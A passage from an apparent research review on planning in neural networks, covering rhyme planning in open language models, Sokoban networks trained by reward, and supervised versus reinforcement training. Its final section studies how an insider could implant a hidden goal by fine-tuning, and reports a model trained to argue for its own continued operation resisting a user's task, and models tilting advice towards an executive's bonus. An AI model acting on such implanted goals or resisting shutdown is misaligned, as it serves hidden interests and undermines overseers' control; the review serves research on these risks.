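- **What the model could still see.** Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording could point towards a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering. A mechanism that finds a rhyme at the last moment could then succeed with either wording, which would hide a modest amount of preparation.
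- **How completely they changed the rhyme.** Hanna and Ameisen had to identify rhyming features by a rule of thumb that missed many of them. A vector of average differences doesn't depend on finding individual features.
- **Which models they used.** Qwen3 models are weak rhymers. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B.

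The findings come closer to showing planning in short phrases. In a few couplets written by the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for a particular word, such as "night", that was active while the model was writing "in the". When they strengthened such features in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes produced a fitting phrase, as in "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had wording adapted to it.

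The models may represent only a rhyme sound in advance, not a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer couplets between two rhyming words, "light" and "night". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, could shift Haiku from "rabbit" to "habit". Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may develop in larger models.

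### The dispute over the line break

In Haiku, the planned words were active at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for a similar site in 14 models. In the larger models, their probes could decode the rhyme at the line break, on average about eight tokens before it appeared. A probe for words equally far ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models seem to gather this information specifically for poetry.

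To see whether the models used it, Ma and Rui paired first lines with different endings, such as "doom" and "dread". They copied activations from the "dread" line into a run on the "doom" line and counted how often the couplet ended with a rhyme for "dread". One such couplet ended "heard a creaking bed". The table gives the results of replacing the activations in every layer at one position.

| Model | Switched rhyme, last word replaced | Switched rhyme, line break replaced |
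|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the activations at the last word. Around layer 30 of 62, that influence moved to the line break, where replacing a single layer's activations switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Five attention heads do most of this transfer, and changing only the information they carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of samples. These figures are imprecise because they come from five pairs of lines (the confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%), but the difference from the other models is too large to be due to sampling error.

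Maar and colleagues got a similar result with steering experiments. Steering at the last word affected every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The line-break effect appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of these two models, so it doesn't depend on instruction tuning. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so the Gemma 2 result doesn't conflict with theirs. Google distilled both models from larger ones, but distillation alone can't explain the effect, because Google also distilled Gemma 3 12B, which doesn't show it.

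A feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night" and is also active at the line break after a first line ending in that rhyme. It isn't active at the break after the second line, when the couplet is complete and no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to such words but not to the line break that follows.

Jacopin at first seemed to have found a planning site in much smaller models. Jacopin suppressed the features for a poem's natural rhyme, injected a feature for another word at each token in turn, and measured the probability that the model would write that word next. In one poem, Gemma 2 2B had to complete the line "And found a hidden passage". Injecting "around" had almost no effect at 31 positions, but at the last position it raised the word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457.

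But the last position comes immediately before the word, so injecting a feature there and seeing its word appear next doesn't show that the model had planned anything. By Nainani and colleagues' criteria, this would count as improvisation. In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction stating that the effective site is the final token of the prompt and that the line break is "causally inert" in both base models. The paper now calls the final token a commitment site.

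Nainani and colleagues found a compatible result in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Given the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met their criteria for planning at any point in the line. Features for speech sounds and features for compulsion (the first line includes "had to grab it") seem to combine just before the last word to produce "habit".

Jacopin also reports that steering vectors and activation patching never produced the target rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, although both methods worked well in Maar and colleagues' and Ma and Rui's experiments. This is probably because Jacopin applied them at the end of the prompt rather than at the end of the line that set the rhyme. Jacopin also counted a success only if one particular word became the model's first choice, while the other two studies accepted any word with the right sound.

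### Remembering a rhyme and planning one

In most of these models, an experimenter can change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line but not at the line break. Intervening at the last word may not change a plan, however. If Ma and Rui replace everything the model stores at "doom" with what it would have stored at "dread", any later token that attends to that position gets the information for "dread", much as if they had edited the prompt. A model that never plans, and attends to the first line for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second, would switch rhymes too.

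Maar and colleagues consider a narrower version of this problem, in which steering only swaps one token for another. They point out that most of their rhyming words are single tokens, so the words in a rhyme family don't share a final token that the vector could encode. The vector must therefore represent something more general, presumably the sound. But a model could remember the sound of a word it has read without planning anything.

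The line break is a better place to look, because it has no sound of its own. If replacing its activations changes the rhyme, the model must have stored information about the rhyme there and used it later. But the model may only have copied the sound of the first line there, without choosing a word. Gemma 3 27B also keeps a usable copy at the last word of the first line. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to just that word or just the line break, the model still rhymed and planned well. It failed only when they blocked both.

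How the model uses the rhyme before the last word therefore matters more than where it stores it. A model that attends to "brick" halfway through the second line, and chooses words that make "trick" a natural ending, is preparing for the rhyme whether or not it keeps a separate plan. The test that removes the first line detects this kind of preparation, and all 23 models passed it. Patching and steering show only that a position influences the rhyme, unless the experimenter also checks the words between that position and the rhyme.

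A simpler explanation could still account for the models that passed. Remembering an "-ight" sound might directly make a model more likely to write phrases that often come before words with that sound, such as "bathed in golden", because the two occur together in poems. The model would then write towards the rhyme without representing "light" or any other final word. This objection applies less to the experiments on "an accountant", because they intervene on features for a specific word, but they test planning only one word ahead.

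### What instruction tuning changes

Three of the studies report results for base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

| Test | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Second lines that point to their rhyme (11 pairs of models) | Above chance in all | Generally higher |
| "An" before a fitting noun (Qwen3) | Slightly better from 1.7B up | Above 80% at 14B |
| "Is" before "1" (Qwen3) | Poor at every size | Near-perfect from 8B up |
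| Code tasks solved by planning (Gemma 2 2B) | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Code tasks solved by improvising (Gemma 2 2B) | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Maar and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning may boost planning, but their planning scores increase with how often a model rhymes at all. A base model produces likely continuations of text, so it may follow the heading "A rhyming couplet" as an instruction less consistently. Its lower score could partly reflect a weaker tendency to rhyme rather than a weaker ability to plan a rhyme.

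The Qwen3 results also suggest that the type of task matters. Base models did better with "a" and "an", where the sentences resemble ordinary text, and worse with the counting task, even though they could compute the right number. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. For the base models, they compared only the answers. The evidence from features comes from the instruction-tuned versions, so it doesn't directly show that the base models choose "an" in the same way.

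Nainani and colleagues examined the internals of both versions of Gemma 2 2B as they wrote short Python programs. They took 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version solved and could classify its method in 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When the model was about to write a comma after the list's name, a feature for the later "1" was already active (Python counts from zero, so "1" selects the second element). Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket and leave out the sorting rule.

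The base model solved only about half of the planning tasks, but it often planned even when it failed. In a task about tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), the correct formula contains "n+2". The base model had features for the "2" but also for a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already has.

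This conclusion fits the other results, but the code experiments support it only weakly. The instruction-tuned model scores 100% because Nainani and colleagues chose tasks it could solve, so the base model was bound to look worse. The planning tasks may also just be harder. The study's criteria can also label a feature as planning when it can't be. In the tetrahedral task, the researchers trace the plan for "2" to the word "find" in "Write a function to find", near the start of the prompt. The model hadn't yet read what to find, so a feature there can't represent a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it may disrupt the program.

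The best evidence that imitation of text can produce word planning therefore comes from Maar and colleagues' base models. The second lines these models write lead up to the rhyme, and when their answer to a question is steered, they change the "a" or "an" before it to match. Since Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen3 base models are among them, word planning doesn't require distillation from a larger model. The planning is weak, though, and mostly seems to extend a few words ahead.

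### Separate circuits for separate tasks

Gemma 2 9B mostly uses different components for different planning tasks. The two attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers a question and has to choose between "a" and "an". A different head, in a later layer, seems particularly important for that choice. If the model had a general planner, which could take any target and work out what should come before it, the same components should take part in different planning tasks.

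Jacopin made a similar comparison between rhyming and recalling facts in Llama 3.2 1B. Five attention heads, all in layers 5 to 11, took part in more than one rhyming prompt, and none was among the ten most important heads for factual recall. This is weaker evidence, because Jacopin used only a handful of rhyming prompts, and the most important head for one of them was also the most important for factual recall. Recalling a fact also doesn't require planning, so the result is little evidence about whether different kinds of planning share a mechanism.

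Qwen3's planning varies even between very similar tasks. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models Spanish descriptions in the same format as the English ones, so they had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and few planning features were active. In Chinese, where a counted noun needs a particular measure word before it, the features for the noun did influence the choice. Swapping these features between sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

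Hanna and Ameisen describe these abilities as piecemeal. The circuits often have the same layout, in which features for the planned word activate other features that prepare for it. But a model seems to learn each ability separately, when it is useful often enough in the training text to reduce the loss and the model has the capacity for it. English articles appear in almost every sentence, while rhyming couplets are rare, so a small model could learn to plan for articles but not for rhymes. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B plans in some programming tasks and improvises in similar ones, which fits this account.

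If this account is right, success on one planning task is a poor guide to whether a model will plan on another. A model that plans for a rhyme may be unable to plan for an outcome that its training text rarely led up to. The tasks could still share a planner at an earlier stage, with separate heads carrying its output to where each task uses it. Nobody has found such a stage in these models, but the studies trace circuits only in fairly small ones and only for targets of a word or a sound. Larger models may combine their separate routines into a more general one.

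## Planning in Sokoban networks trained by reinforcement, for comparison

The chess networks and language models seem to look only a few moves or words ahead. A small network trained by reinforcement to play the puzzle game Sokoban plans about 50 moves ahead, and researchers have traced in its weights how it builds these plans. But it also differs from the imitation-trained networks in ways other than its training.

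### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area enclosed by walls.

The network, DRC(3,3), is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one move to the next. Its three layers run three times before each move. Each layer applies the same small blocks of weights, called kernels, at every square of the board, so information mostly spreads from a square to its neighbours.

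Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a version with 1.29 million parameters. It received no solutions to copy, no search program and no model of the rules. Each move cost 0.1, pushing a box onto a target earned 1, pushing one off a target cost 1, and finishing the level earned 10. A solution of n moves that never pushes a box off a target therefore earns

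4 × 1 + 10 − 0.1n = 14 − 0.1n

or 11 points for 30 moves.

### Reading and redirecting the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Some of that future might be predictable from the layout of the level alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) checked this on their own DRC(3,3) network by training comparison probes on the board instead of the activations. The comparison probes did far worse, even though the probes on the activations had only 160 parameters and read one square at a time.

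Bush and colleagues then tried to redirect the plan in 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

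They had to suppress the short route at every step, so the network didn't keep following the new plan on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing a poor plan on their network, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

On difficult standard levels, changing a box's planned direction changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when success required only one of the three alternative directions to work. The network often did not make the intended push when it would have trapped the box.

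### Pacing to gain time

If an experimenter holds the player still at the start of a level, the network keeps updating its internal state. Six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the plan that the probe decoded became longer and more accurate. In levels that the network could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

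The network also learned to gain extra time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box. It usually does this within the first five moves, even though every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. A four-step circle loses 0.4 points and finishing a level adds 10, so circling raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points.

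Several experiments suggest that most of this pacing is not accidental:

- At the start of a circle, the decoded plan was worse than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 score of 51% against 68%), and it then improved faster.
- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
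- They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty. The cheaper this was, the more often the network stood still instead of walking in circles.

Bush and colleagues found that the benefit of extra thinking time emerged during training. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million moves, the better a probe could decode the network's plan, the more additional levels the network solved when given five thinking steps.

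### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan. The network's internal state has 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. Many channels stand for a direction. A high value in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down.

Suppose a box has to cross a 3×3 patch of open floor to reach a target in the opposite corner. One possible plan looks like this:

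| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box, ↓ | | |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | |
| Row 3 | → | → | Target |

The "down" channel is active at the two squares with a down arrow, and the "right" channel at the two with a right arrow.

The network builds the route from both ends. Kernels that respond to the board first activate "down" at the box and "right" at the square next to the target. A forward kernel then extends "down" from row 1 to row 2, where the first push would leave the box. A backward kernel extends "right" from column 2 to column 1 of the bottom row, because a push from column 1 would bring the box to column 2. A turning kernel connects the two parts, since a box pushed down from row 2 lands on the square where the rightward pushes begin. Together, the kernels encode where a push moves a box, so the network has learned part of a model of the game without being given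 one.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing through them. The same kernels can carry a negative value back along a route that has reached a dead end, weakening the route until another can replace it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues found moments when part of a plan faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% of cases in the channels for nearer moves.

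The network needs both sets of channels because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channels hold the later push until the earlier one is over.

To check that the network relies on these stored plans, the researchers erased what the 59 channels involved in planning had carried over from the previous move. This cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Their account doesn't explain how the network decides to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

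### Choosing between two routes

In the 3×3 example, the box could also go right twice and then down twice. When a level has two equally good routes like these, the network represents both at first. At the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, and within two moves the slightly stronger one shuts off the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active.

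In a further experiment, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore tends to favour whichever route connects to the target first. It usually takes the shorter route because short routes take less time to build, and it doesn't seem to compare their lengths.

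This is better evidence of search than any of the imitation-trained networks has provided. The network represents two continuations, and changing how close one is to completion changes its choice. The 2024 study had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because it found no value assigned to each plan. The two findings are compatible if routes compete while the network is still building them, without each receiving a score at the end. Bush and colleagues had already described the process as resembling a parallel search from both ends, based on inspecting examples, but the later study identified the weights responsible.

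### Comparison with the imitation-trained networks

| Network | How far ahead | Extra computation | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | 3rd move clearly, 7th barely | None within a move | Later moves in two lines affect the choice |
| Open language models | Mostly a few words | Only by writing more tokens | No comparison shown |
| Sokoban network | About 50 steps | Solves more levels | Two routes compete until one wins |

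The difference in horizon is smaller than it looks. Pushing a box down a corridor can take ten steps but involve only one decision, while every chess move involves a new choice and an opponent's reply. The Sokoban network can also build its plan over many moves, whereas Leela's has to redo its computation at every move.

Networks can also benefit from extra computation without reinforcement learning. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues trained recurrent networks on pictures of 9×9 mazes with the correct path marked. The networks ran for at most 30 rounds in training. When they ran for longer, they solved 97% of 59×59 mazes and 74% of 201×201 mazes. To encourage this, training sometimes started from a partial solution and used the ordinary supervised loss to teach the network to make further progress. Architecture also matters. In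 *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), recurrent networks did better on larger mazes than feed-forward networks of the same depth, although both learned from solved mazes.

These maze networks may not plan, however. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, retested one of them and found that its answers matched those of dead-end filling in 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. Dead-end filling blocks off dead ends until only the solution remains, without considering a route as a sequence of moves. Like dead-end filling, the network failed on mazes with loops. But it also failed on 28% of small mazes where the start had more than one exit, which dead-end filling would have solved. More computation can therefore improve an answer without look-ahead, so the case for planning in Sokoban depends on experiments that examine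 the network's internals.

The Sokoban network learned when to delay acting, which is harder to match in the supervised cases. Bansal and colleagues decided how many rounds their networks ran. Reward can directly teach a network when to delay, because acting too soon loses the level. A network trained on another player's moves would learn to pause where that player paused, whether or not its own plan was ready.

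### An experiment that would isolate reinforcement

The Sokoban network differs from the imitation cases in architecture, task and training, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the longer plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a feed-forward network trained by reward on Sokoban forms a plan that influences its behaviour, so a recurrent design isn't necessary for planning in this game. But this network was also trained by reward, so the effect of the training signal remains unknown.

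A controlled experiment would train one DRC(3,3) network by reward, record its moves, and train an identical network to copy them. Reinforcement learning both exposes a network to the consequences of its own moves and trains it on rewards. A third network, trained with the on-policy distillation method described in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), could help separate the effects of these two factors.

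| Network | Who chooses the moves in training | What the network learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | The network itself | Rewards |
| Behaviour cloning | The finished reinforcement network | That network's moves |
| On-policy distillation | The network itself | The moves the finished network would have made |

The researchers would then look for path channels, extension kernels and competition between routes in all three networks. They would need to train several networks of each kind and compare them at similar success rates, because a weaker network may have learned less of everything. The original network also learned to predict its future reward, which could encourage planning, so either all three should have this extra task or none should. They should also repeat the cloning with the circles removed from the recorded games, to see whether the copy still learns to use extra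 time.

The choice of recorded moves also matters. Wang and colleagues proved that supervised training on a model's own successes is equivalent to simple reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that this equivalence extends to mixtures that include successes from other sources, with different weights. A copy trained on successes from throughout the first network's training could therefore receive much of the same signal as the original. Using only the finished network's moves would give a clearer contrast.

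Nobody seems to have published this experiment with a Sokoban network. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on finding paths through a graph, but they started reinforcement learning from the model they had already trained on examples.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning in language models playing Sokoban. They trained the supervised models on levels with one box on a 6×6 grid. Models that copied only the correct moves did well on similar levels but much worse with larger grids or a second box. Training on examples with written reasoning helped considerably. When they also varied the instructions, the supervised models matched or beat their reinforcement-trained models.

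This suggests that the content of the examples can matter as much as the training method. But the written reasoning came from a model that had been trained on the task by reinforcement, so reward had shaped what the supervised models copied. Lin and colleagues also measured only the networks' behaviour, not their internals.

### A proof that reward can teach tree search

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) proves that a simple transformer can learn depth-first search from reward alone. The transformer moves through a tree that it can't see in advance. At each step it sees only which node it is at and whether that node is the goal, a wrong leaf or neither. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and the attempt ends if it repeats an action at the same node.

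Training gives the transformer's two attention heads different jobs. One keeps track of the branches already tried at the current node, and the other recognises a wrong leaf and sends the transformer back up. If each node has k children, training on trees one level deep isn't enough, because the success rate on trees of depth l is then at most on the order of

1 / k^(l−1)

After further training on trees two levels deep, the transformer also learns to leave a node once it has tried all the node's children. It can then find the goal in deeper trees with probability as close to 1 as desired, up to the maximum depth the training was set up for.

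The proof depends on strong assumptions. All the trainable weights start at zero, many other weights stay fixed at zero, and the vectors for different nodes, actions and labels are orthogonal. The goal is equally likely to lie down any branch, training follows the exact average gradient, and most of the weights are frozen before the second stage. The transformer searches by walking through the tree, so it can discover a dead end by entering it, without representing it beforehand. Kim and colleagues' networks learned to explore hidden trees in a similar way by copying recorded searches, so this kind of search doesn't require reinforcement.

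## Whether supervised data could make a model pursue an implanted goal flexibly

An insider at an AI company who wanted to implant a goal in a language model would start from a capable model, often one that had already learned to plan with the help of reinforcement learning, and would only need to change what it plans for. The experiments on imitation alone test whether supervised data can create an ability to plan, but we also need to know whether it can redirect an existing one.

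For supervised data to produce flexible pursuit of an implanted goal, four things have to be true:

1. The model can already plan.
2. Supervised examples can set what it plans for.
3. The goal then guides its choices in situations that no example covered.
4. The pursuit lasts through long tasks and later training.

The third has the weakest support. Several experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but a goal is only one possible cause of those effects.

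### A shopping assistant meets an obstacle

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a shopping assistant on thousands of conversations in which it recommends printers from a company called Halden. In every example, Halden has a suitable printer in stock. After release, a customer needs a printer by Friday, and Halden can't deliver for two weeks.

Training may have produced only a habit of naming Halden when some feature of the conversation, such as a question about printers, triggers it. The assistant would then recommend Halden despite the deadline. Or the deadline might make the conversation so unlike the training examples that the habit isn't triggered, and the assistant answers as it would have before the fine-tuning.

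A persona is a character that affects many kinds of response. The assistant might have learned to act like a pushy salesperson, for example. It would then tell the customer that a Halden is worth the wait, but it might also flatter or exaggerate in conversations unrelated to printers, because such a character talks that way.

An assistant with a goal would represent the outcome, a sale for Halden, and choose steps towards it. For example, it might suggest printing at a library until the Halden printer arrives, even though no training example mentioned libraries.

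A case where the usual behaviour works against the goal is a better test of which of these the model had learned. One clever answer wouldn't settle it, since a good salesperson might also think of the library.

| | Halden can't deliver by Friday | Praising a brand would lose the sale | The question has nothing to do with shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Recommends Halden anyway, or doesn't mention it | Praises Halden | Answers as before |
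| Persona | Urges the customer to wait | Probably praises Halden | May be pushy here too |
| Goal | Looks for a way to keep the sale | Stops praising Halden | Answers as before, unless a sale is possible |

The habit, the persona and the goal fit the training data equally well, since all three lead to the same recommendation in the examples. Which one the model learns depends on what it could already do and on details of the data.

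The distinction between a persona and a goal can also be unclear. If the model plays a loyal Halden employee well enough to work out what such an employee would do in any situation, it may behave just as it would if it had the goal itself.

### Choosing a model that can plan

The first condition is the easiest to meet, because an insider can choose the model. A base model would be a poor choice, since those researchers have tested mostly plan a few words ahead and use largely separate circuits for different tasks.

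A more capable model can also plan in written reasoning, where its number of layers limits it less. But anyone who reads the reasoning may notice the plan, which is a disadvantage for the insider.

A model that plans can work towards a target supplied from outside. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when researchers injected a word for it to write towards, but they had to repeat the injection for each poem. To implant a goal, fine-tuning would have to make the model supply the target itself in every relevant conversation.

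If an insider succeeded with a model that had learned to plan through reinforcement learning, the result would show that supervised data can redirect an existing ability to plan, leaving open whether imitation can create that ability.

### Predicting an author means modelling the author's goals

The case that imitation is enough to set a goal begins with what it takes to predict text. People write for reasons. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes an author as someone who has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I, and produces an utterance U:

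(B, D) → I → U

A language model receives only the text, U, but inferring the beliefs, desires and intentions behind it helps the model predict what comes next. Andreas imagines a text that claims rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to guess what else someone who believes this would say, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both. A small recurrent network learned to predict 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. By the fifth token, a linear probe could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type, and 89% of the articles it wrote were consistent with that type. Training on prediction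 alone had taught the network to represent the author and to use that representation when writing.

Andreas also reviews evidence from real text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single neuron that indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing the neuron's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In another study, language models answered questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of answers were true. Attributing the answers to a careful professor who wanted to be truthful raised the share to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to under 20%.

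On this view, pretraining has already taught the model how people behave when they want to sell something. Fine-tuning on the Halden conversations would only need to make the model write the assistant's replies, by default, as such a person would. It would not have to create a goal.

There is some evidence that current models act on goals they find in their context. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. When given a document showing that the chief executive's bonus depended on reaching an income target, the models tilted their advice towards securing the bonus. Nobody had trained them to favour this executive, so they must have inferred whose interests to serve from their role and the document, then worked out which recommendation would serve them. But frontier models have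 usually had reinforcement learning as well as imitation training, and this goal came from the prompt, whereas an implanted goal has to come from the weights.

Andreas doesn't claim that a language model as a whole has goals. The encyclopedia network could write as any of the encyclopedia's authors, and it wasn't committed to any of them when it started an article. Andreas also describes the representations found in real models as narrow ones that help with particular tasks. Someone's wish to express a positive opinion is simpler to represent than a goal that the model has to reach in several steps. None of these experiments tested for plans.

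### Supervised training, reward and changed rules

The main argument that flexible behaviour requires reward comes from experiments in which the rules change after training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings were all worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions, but the test required relative ones such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt stated the new rule each time.

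| Accuracy under the changed rule | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text (per step) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images (per step) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Further supervised training made the model worse at every changed task, and nearly destroyed its ability to navigate with the new directions. Reinforcement learning produced modest gains, but Chu and colleagues found that it worked only after supervised training had taught the model the output format. The model trained with reinforcement learning could also revise its answers after feedback from a checking program.

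Lin and colleagues repeated the supervised part of the experiment and asked why it failed. The model learned to play Sokoban by answering "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the test prompt told it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, its success rate fell to zero. They then built a fake test that gave the same new instructions but accepted only the old words. A model based on Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 98% of ordinary levels, solved 93% in the fake test. It could still play Sokoban, but it ignored the new instructions. The instructions had been identical in every training example, so the model had learned to respond only to the parts of the prompt that varied.

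The results for the Qwen model show that their two remedies, varied instructions and written reasoning, solve different problems:

| Training | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Card game, new values for J, Q and K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| Varied instructions | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| Both | 98% | 40% | 89% |
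| Reinforcement after brief supervised training | 69% | 10% | 80% |

The last column uses Chu and colleagues' own rule change. Varying the instructions hardly helped there, perhaps because the new card values also introduced numbers larger than any in training. Written reasoning, which came from a reinforcement-trained model, accounted for nearly all the improvement. Lin and colleagues also used the test results to choose each method's best checkpoint, which probably makes all the figures somewhat too high. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the training data, and it cites work in which supervised training on another model's outputs matched or beat reinforcement learning.

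Jin and colleagues followed two models through supervised training and then reinforcement learning on the card game. The Llama model's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at 17.5% early in supervised training, then fell to 9.0% while its performance on the original rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning raised it to 15.4%. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, then returned to 19.7%. Neither model finished above its earlier peak, so reinforcement learning seems to have restored an ability that too much narrow training had damaged. When supervised training went on for too long, reinforcement learning could no longer fully restore that ability.

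These results weaken the claim that only reward can produce flexible behaviour. But they don't show that an implanted goal would generalise, because the new rule was in the prompt in every test, and a model passes by following that instruction. When Halden can't deliver, the assistant has no instruction about what to do for Halden and would have to work that out from the goal.

Lin and colleagues' result suggests that if every example ends with a recommendation of Halden, the model may learn to produce the name without representing why, because the company never varies. The narrow training might also damage the general competence the model would need to pursue the goal flexibly.

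### Giving the model a reason

Training examples can also state the purpose behind a behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether stating the purpose makes the behaviour appear in more situations. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to mathematics.

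| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral sentence added | 62.5% |
| With the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

The last row is surprising because the model learned to box its answers without any loss on the box. De la Fuente and Conmy's simple explanation is that the trained model writes that it always boxes its answers, then continues consistently with that sentence. The behaviour also spread when the sentence appeared at different places in the response.

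A stated policy can therefore extend a behaviour to new situations, but the behaviour is still closer to a habit than a goal. Boxing an answer achieves nothing further, and the model has only one way to do it. Caution is also needed because the neutral sentence produced most of the effect, even though its only content was that the question belonged to a larger set of problems. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Other filler sentences gave results between 21.5% and 62.5%.

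Their other experiments used behaviours with more room for choice. In one, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to give weight to animal suffering, using ordinary questions about food, pets and pest control. On 200 new prompts, the model showed more concern for animals when its training examples explicitly cited animal suffering than when they gave only practical reasons for the same advice. It answered a question about setting up software as usual, without mentioning animals. A goal or a well-defined persona would produce this pattern of showing the trait only where it was relevant, but a habit triggered by mentions of animals would also leave the software answer unchanged.

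In the experiment closest to the Halden case, the model learned from single replies that argued for its own continued operation. De la Fuente and Conmy then put it through 36 conversations of up to eight turns about being shut down, replaced or moved. Again, the model showed the strongest self-preservation when the training replies gave an explicit first-person reason. In one conversation, it worked at a university help desk during an account migration, and the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model instead recommended keeping itself available, citing the troubleshooting knowledge it had built up and the risks of a change.

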